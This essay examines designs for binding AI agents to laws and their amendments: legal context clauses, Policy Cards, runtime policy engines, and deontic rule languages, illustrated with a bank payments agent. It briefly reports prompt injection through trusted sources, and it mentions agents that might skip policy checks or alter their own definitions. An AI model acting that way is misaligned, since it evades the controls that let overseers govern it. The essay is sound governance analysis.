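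An ordinary contract often requires a party to obey all applicable laws without listing them. In this architecture, a "legal context clause" identifies the statutes, regulations and judgments that apply to particular places and activities. The facts of each act determine which of these are relevant, so a payment to Singapore could fall under different provisions from a payment within Australia. Software then fetches the current version of each statute from an official interface or, if there is none, from the published text. The parties can choose an older version instead. The system treats each judgment according to its current status and records when a higher court reverses it.

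A legislature or court can therefore change what the agent may do without anyone editing the contract. The office that runs the register can also do this by publishing an amendment late.

The interlock applies a provision in one of three ways:

1. If somebody has coded the provision, a rule engine runs the code. The same facts always give the same result, so an auditor can repeat the decision.
2. If nobody has coded it, an evaluator named in the contract compares the act with the text. The evaluator can be a language model, a person or a combination.
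3. If the matter remains unclear, or the contract says so, the interlock escalates it.

A coded clause can accompany a contract's words without translating them. Blycha and colleagues imagine a contract that tells an agent to act "as a good agent". The code beside those words makes the agent check in five times every 24 hours to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buy none if nobody answers. The parties or their lawyers approve each coded clause before it takes effect, and by default the words prevail over the code in a later dispute. This approach avoids turning a vague standard into a formula, but the code may still block acts that the standard permits or allow acts that it forbids. The parties can therefore also have the evaluator judge the same act.

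By default, the evaluator's assessment is only advisory, but the contract can give it more weight. The log records which version of each provision the system applied, which version of the evaluator assessed the act, and a hash of the evaluator's input. A bank that treats a model's answer as decisive can use the log to check whether a change in interpretation coincided with a change of model.

The architecture places stricter controls on changes that begin inside the system than on changes in the law. A component that learns from past decisions may tighten the agent's limits by itself, but needs a responsible person's approval to loosen them. An amendment that arrives through the legal context clause needs no approval unless the contract requires it. The bank's own limits stay in place, so the agent can't spend more just because a legislature relaxes a rule. But a new duty or definition could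 govern the agent before anyone at the bank has read it.

The system discourages reflexive approval by narrowing the agent's authority or requiring a second approver when there is a flood of escalations. The log records who approved each act, and the interlock carries out only the exact act that person approved. Blycha and colleagues accept that someone can still approve a request without thinking.

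### Evidence, limits and patents

Blycha and colleagues are running simulations at a supercomputing facility to compare the architecture with ordinary controls, but have not yet published results. They have also deferred detailed specification of the protocol that would let one company's agent prove its authority to another's.

The closest evidence cited concerns a simpler system that gives public-sector advice. Kereopa-Yorke and Praino placed a layer of fixed rules between users and four leading models. The layer checked sources and citations, and declined risky questions or passed them to a person. It improved every model across about 12,600 scored answers for two Australian states, but the tests involved single answers, not agents that act. In an earlier study of a similar layer, researchers used a snapshot of approved sources and did not test what happened when an entry expired, a policy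 changed or someone replaced the model. The results support putting rules outside the model, but provide little evidence about updating them.

The earlier study also found that the layer made the models more vulnerable to prompt injection hidden in the sources on its list, because it presented every one of those sources as authoritative. An integrity check and one extra field in the model's response fixed the affected cases. A legal context clause similarly specifies which texts software should trust, so a false text that got into a register could be more dangerous than the same text on an ordinary web page.

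Blycha and colleagues list other limits. A poorly drafted contract of this kind can do more harm than having none. Two companies may apply different versions of a shared contract, and for most acts the system detects the mismatch only afterwards. People outside the contract who suffer harm must rely on ordinary law. The architecture also has little control over unregistered agents, except that registered parties can refuse to deal with them. Its claims to prevent certain failures "by construction" still need a formal specification and an account of possible attacks.

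Most of the team work for Nooriam, which has filed two of the three sets of provisional patent applications on the architecture. Three of them also work for LexChip, which filed the third. The team argue that companies that build agents should not own the legal infrastructure that governs those agents, because they would have a conflict of interest. A private company with patents on that infrastructure would have one too. The team describe the protocols as open to anyone, but they grant no licence under the patent applications in their paper, so a government would need to settle licensing before building on the design.

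### Agreeing today to tomorrow's amendments

Someone who agrees to follow a law "as amended from time to time" accepts future amendments without knowing what they will say. A legislature that refers to another body's rules can do the same, or it can adopt only the text as it stands on a given day. Adopting future changes saves the legislature from constantly updating its law but lets the other body alter that law.

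In the United States, whether Congress may delegate lawmaking power depends partly on who receives it. Congress may delegate to an agency if the statute gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test the Supreme Court set in 1928. Congress may also adopt future state law. Under the Assimilative Crimes Act of 1948, an act on federal land, such as a military base, can be a federal crime because the surrounding state punishes it. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Court allowed a prosecution that relied on a Texas law passed two years after the federal Act. It regarded the Act as Congress's own continuing decision to match state law.

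Courts are more suspicious when the power goes to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in which a private company estimates how much money is needed, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision. Yet under the Commission's rules, the company's figures count as approved if the Commission does nothing for 14 days. An operator that copied this arrangement could refuse an update, but an update could also take effect without anyone having read it.

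State courts can be stricter. Pennsylvania once required doctors to assess injured workers under the most recent edition of a guide from the American Medical Association, so a new edition could reduce a worker's benefits without a vote in the legislature. In *Protz* (2017), the state's supreme court held that the legislature had unlawfully given away its power. The following year, the legislature named a particular printing of the sixth edition instead. Similarly, when a federal agency incorporates an outside document, such as an engineering standard, into a regulation, only the approved edition counts, and the agency must amend the regulation to adopt a newer one.

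These limits apply to public bodies. A bank may generally agree to follow someone else's future rules, and a valid amendment to banking law binds it whether it agreed or not. However, the bank usually has no duty to accept a vendor's or trade association's encoding of that amendment. It could follow the amended law but, like Pennsylvania, name the exact version of the encoding that its agent may use.

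American courts commonly read into a contract the law in force when the parties signed it, but not later changes unless the wording shows that the parties wanted them. Contract drafters therefore write "as amended from time to time" when they refer to a law. Courts are less willing to enforce changes when one party controls the text. In 2007, a federal appeals court held that a customer of the phone company Talk America was not bound by new terms that the company had posted on its website without telling him.

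People who work under a paper contract have to read an amendment before they can follow it, but software that acts on the same clause can apply the change before they have read it.

### Rule files that change only with approval

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a design in which new law changes an agent's constraints only after people have approved a rule based on it. A Policy Card is a file that accompanies one deployed agent and lists what the agent may do, must not do and must refer to a person. The card cites the laws behind its rules, but an amendment to one of those laws changes nothing until somebody edits the card. Compliance specialists write the rules, and engineers make sure the agent conforms to them. Any edit creates a new version, which must also be approved. A temporary exception must name its approver and expire after a stated time.

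One sample card governs a British payments agent. The agent may pay up to 2,000 to an established payee if the customer has passed identity checks and the payment looks low-risk. It must escalate any payment with a risk score of 0.70 or more, and any payment of 1,000 or more to a new payee. It must refuse a payment that matches a sanctions list.

The rules Mavračić prints leave gaps. A low-risk payment of 3,000 to an established payee is too large for the agent to make freely but does not trigger escalation or refusal. No rule covers a low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee either. The rest of the card, or the software that enforces it, would have to supply a default, and whoever chose that default would be making part of the bank's policy.

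Mavračić has published the file format, a validator and sample cards for finance, healthcare and defence. The validator checks, for instance, that a card does not expire before it starts and that every rule ends in "allow", "deny" or "require escalation". The listed checks do not include one for payments that no rule covers. The samples pass, which shows that the files are well formed but not that an agent would obey them.

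Approving a file also achieves little if the operator later changes the agent or the agent changes itself. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a Policy Engine that stores a hash of each agent's approved definition. At the start of every task, the engine hashes the running agent and compares the result with the stored hash. If someone has revised a prompt or added a tool, the hashes differ and the operator must register the agent again.

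When the law changes a reporting threshold, this check catches the change if the operator keeps the threshold in the agent's prompt, because editing the prompt changes the hash. If the agent instead fetches the threshold from a feed during a task, the agent's definition stays the same and the check passes. A bank that wants to approve every legal change should therefore keep the rule in the registered definition or register the rule file separately.

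The Policy Engine also takes into account what the agent has already done. Each policy is a function π(A, P, s, Σ), which gives the probability that the proposed action would break that policy. A is the agent, P is the list of steps it has taken, s is the proposed action, and Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents. In the payments example, a third payment of 2,000 looks harmless alone, but P shows that it brings the day's total to 6,000. If a different agent had made each payment, the total could be found only from Σ.

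The engine combines the results of all the policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If one policy gives 0.1 and another gives 0.2, v is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. This is the true probability of at least one violation only if the two risks are independent. If two rules about the same transfer overlap, v counts much of the same risk twice.

Kaptein and colleagues propose that each organisation set a budget for the expected number of violations and get as much useful work done as it can within that budget. This may suit a company's internal policies, but a bank that must report every transfer above a threshold cannot legally miss any. Whoever sets the budget can also loosen the constraints by raising it, without changing any rule.

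They present a conceptual framework, with no implementation or experimental results of their own. They argue that compliance is not guaranteed if the agent chooses whether to consult the Policy Engine. This concern applies to Policy Cards when agents read and enforce their own, which Mavračić allows alongside enforcement by an outside gateway.

### Duties, exemptions and priorities

Many policy engines can only allow or deny an action, but banking law also imposes duties, such as filing a report after a payment. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language called Rei that can express these duties as obligations. "Deontic" means "concerning duties and permissions." Rei also has permissions, prohibitions, and dispensations, which release someone from an obligation. Separate priority rules state which rule applies when rules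 conflict.

In one example, a payments agent may not make a high-value payment, but approval from a treasury officer overrides the ban. An approved payment creates a duty to file a currency report with the US authorities within 15 days, unless the customer is legally exempt. A logic engine outside the language model makes each decision and denies anything that no rule permits.

The example also shows that precise code can misstate the law. The printed policy requires the report for every approved payment, whatever the amount and whether or not it is in cash, but American law requires it only for cash transactions above $10,000. The engine would run the wrong version as reliably as a correct one, though Joshi and colleagues offer the policy as an illustration and a bank would correct it before use.

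One design is meant to prevent "authority creep", in which staff relax an agent's limits bit by bit until nobody can say who decided to trust it with so much. If the payment limit is part of the rule base, raising it requires a recorded policy change. The engine logs a hash of the rule base with every decision, so an auditor can identify which version the engine used.

People can also change what a rule covers without editing the rule. Rei uses a classification of the things rules apply to. If a ban covers all protected health records and someone adds genetic test results to that category, the ban covers them at once. Joshi and colleagues see this as an advantage because nobody has to update a long list in every rule. But removing a category by mistake would lift the ban on it just as quickly, so changes to the classification need the same approval as changes to the rules.

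The team built a prototype that returned each decision in under 10 milliseconds on a single machine, so such rules can run fast enough for everyday use. The prototype only simulates the credential check, by matching the issuer's name instead of verifying a signature, so the team haven't shown that the system would reject a forged approval from the treasury officer. They are still connecting it to production agent systems.

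### Extending a rule without overriding it

Joshi and colleagues leave open how to let a lower authority extend a higher authority's rules without overriding them. In the payments example, the regulator is the higher authority and the bank is the lower one. Some changes by the bank are easy to classify and others are not:

| The bank's change | Effect on the regulator's rule |
|---|---|
| Report related payments above 3,000 instead of 5,000 | Extends it: the agent still reports everything the regulator requires, plus some payments it does not |
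| Report related payments only above 8,000 | Overrides it for payments between 5,000 and 8,000 |
| Define "related" as "to the same recipient" | Depends on what the regulator's word means, which a court may have to decide |
| Forbid the agent to send customer data outside the bank | Overrides it: the agent can no longer file the report |

Software can settle the first two by comparing numbers, but no protocol can settle the third until someone with authority defines the word. The last change looks like an ordinary safety measure, and a check that accepted every new restriction would approve it.

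Existing tools mostly check for changes that give an agent more access. According to Blycha and colleagues, NVIDIA's OpenShell, which confines agents to a restricted environment, checks each proposed policy change and holds any that would add access, such as a login to another computer, for a person to review. Their own architecture would prevent anyone from delegating more authority than they hold, though they have not yet proved that this limit holds at every step of a delegation. Both methods treat a reduction in authority as safe, which is reasonable for access to files. But an agent with a legal duty can break the law if it lacks a permission it needs to fulfill that duty. A delegated update therefore needs a second test, to check that the agent can still do everything the higher rule requires.

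### The payments agent under two designs

Suppose one bank uses a legal context clause and lets a language model evaluate any text nobody has coded. Another bank uses a Policy Card, and its compliance officer decides that "related" means "from the same sender on the same day". Both banks then receive the amendment that lowers the threshold for related payments to 5,000.

| Event | Bank with a legal context clause | Bank with a Policy Card |
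|---|---|---|
| 20 February: the regulator publishes the amendment | Nothing changes, because the amendment is not yet in force | Staff must notice the amendment and write a new card |
| 27 February: the regulator withdraws it, in one version of events | Nothing changes, if the register shows the withdrawal | Staff must cancel the new card |
| 1 March: the amendment takes effect, if not withdrawn | The agent uses the new text once the register shows it as in force | The agent uses the new card if staff have approved it, and otherwise keeps the old threshold |
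| 2 March: a customer makes three payments of 2,000 | The model decides whether they are related, and might decide differently another day | The agent reports 6,000 under the new card |
| 10 April: a court defines "related" | The ruling counts once someone adds it to the clause | The ruling counts once staff approve another card |

The bank with the clause is more likely to be on time, but it may act on a reading nobody there has approved. The bank with the card knows which reading its agent uses, but if its compliance officer is ill at the end of February, the agent will miss the report on 2 March. The officer could set the old card to expire on 28 February, but without a valid card the agent might have to stop all payments.

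The bank with the clause could reduce its risk by escalating every payment that depends on new, uncoded text to a human reviewer. The lower threshold would then apply from 1 March, and the reviewer would decide what "related" means. A busy bank could do this only for a short time. If 400 payments a day needed a decision and each took three minutes, reviewers would have 20 hours of work a day. The bank would need to settle on one meaning within the first few days, have a lawyer approve a coded clause for it, and escalate only the payments that the new clause does not cover.
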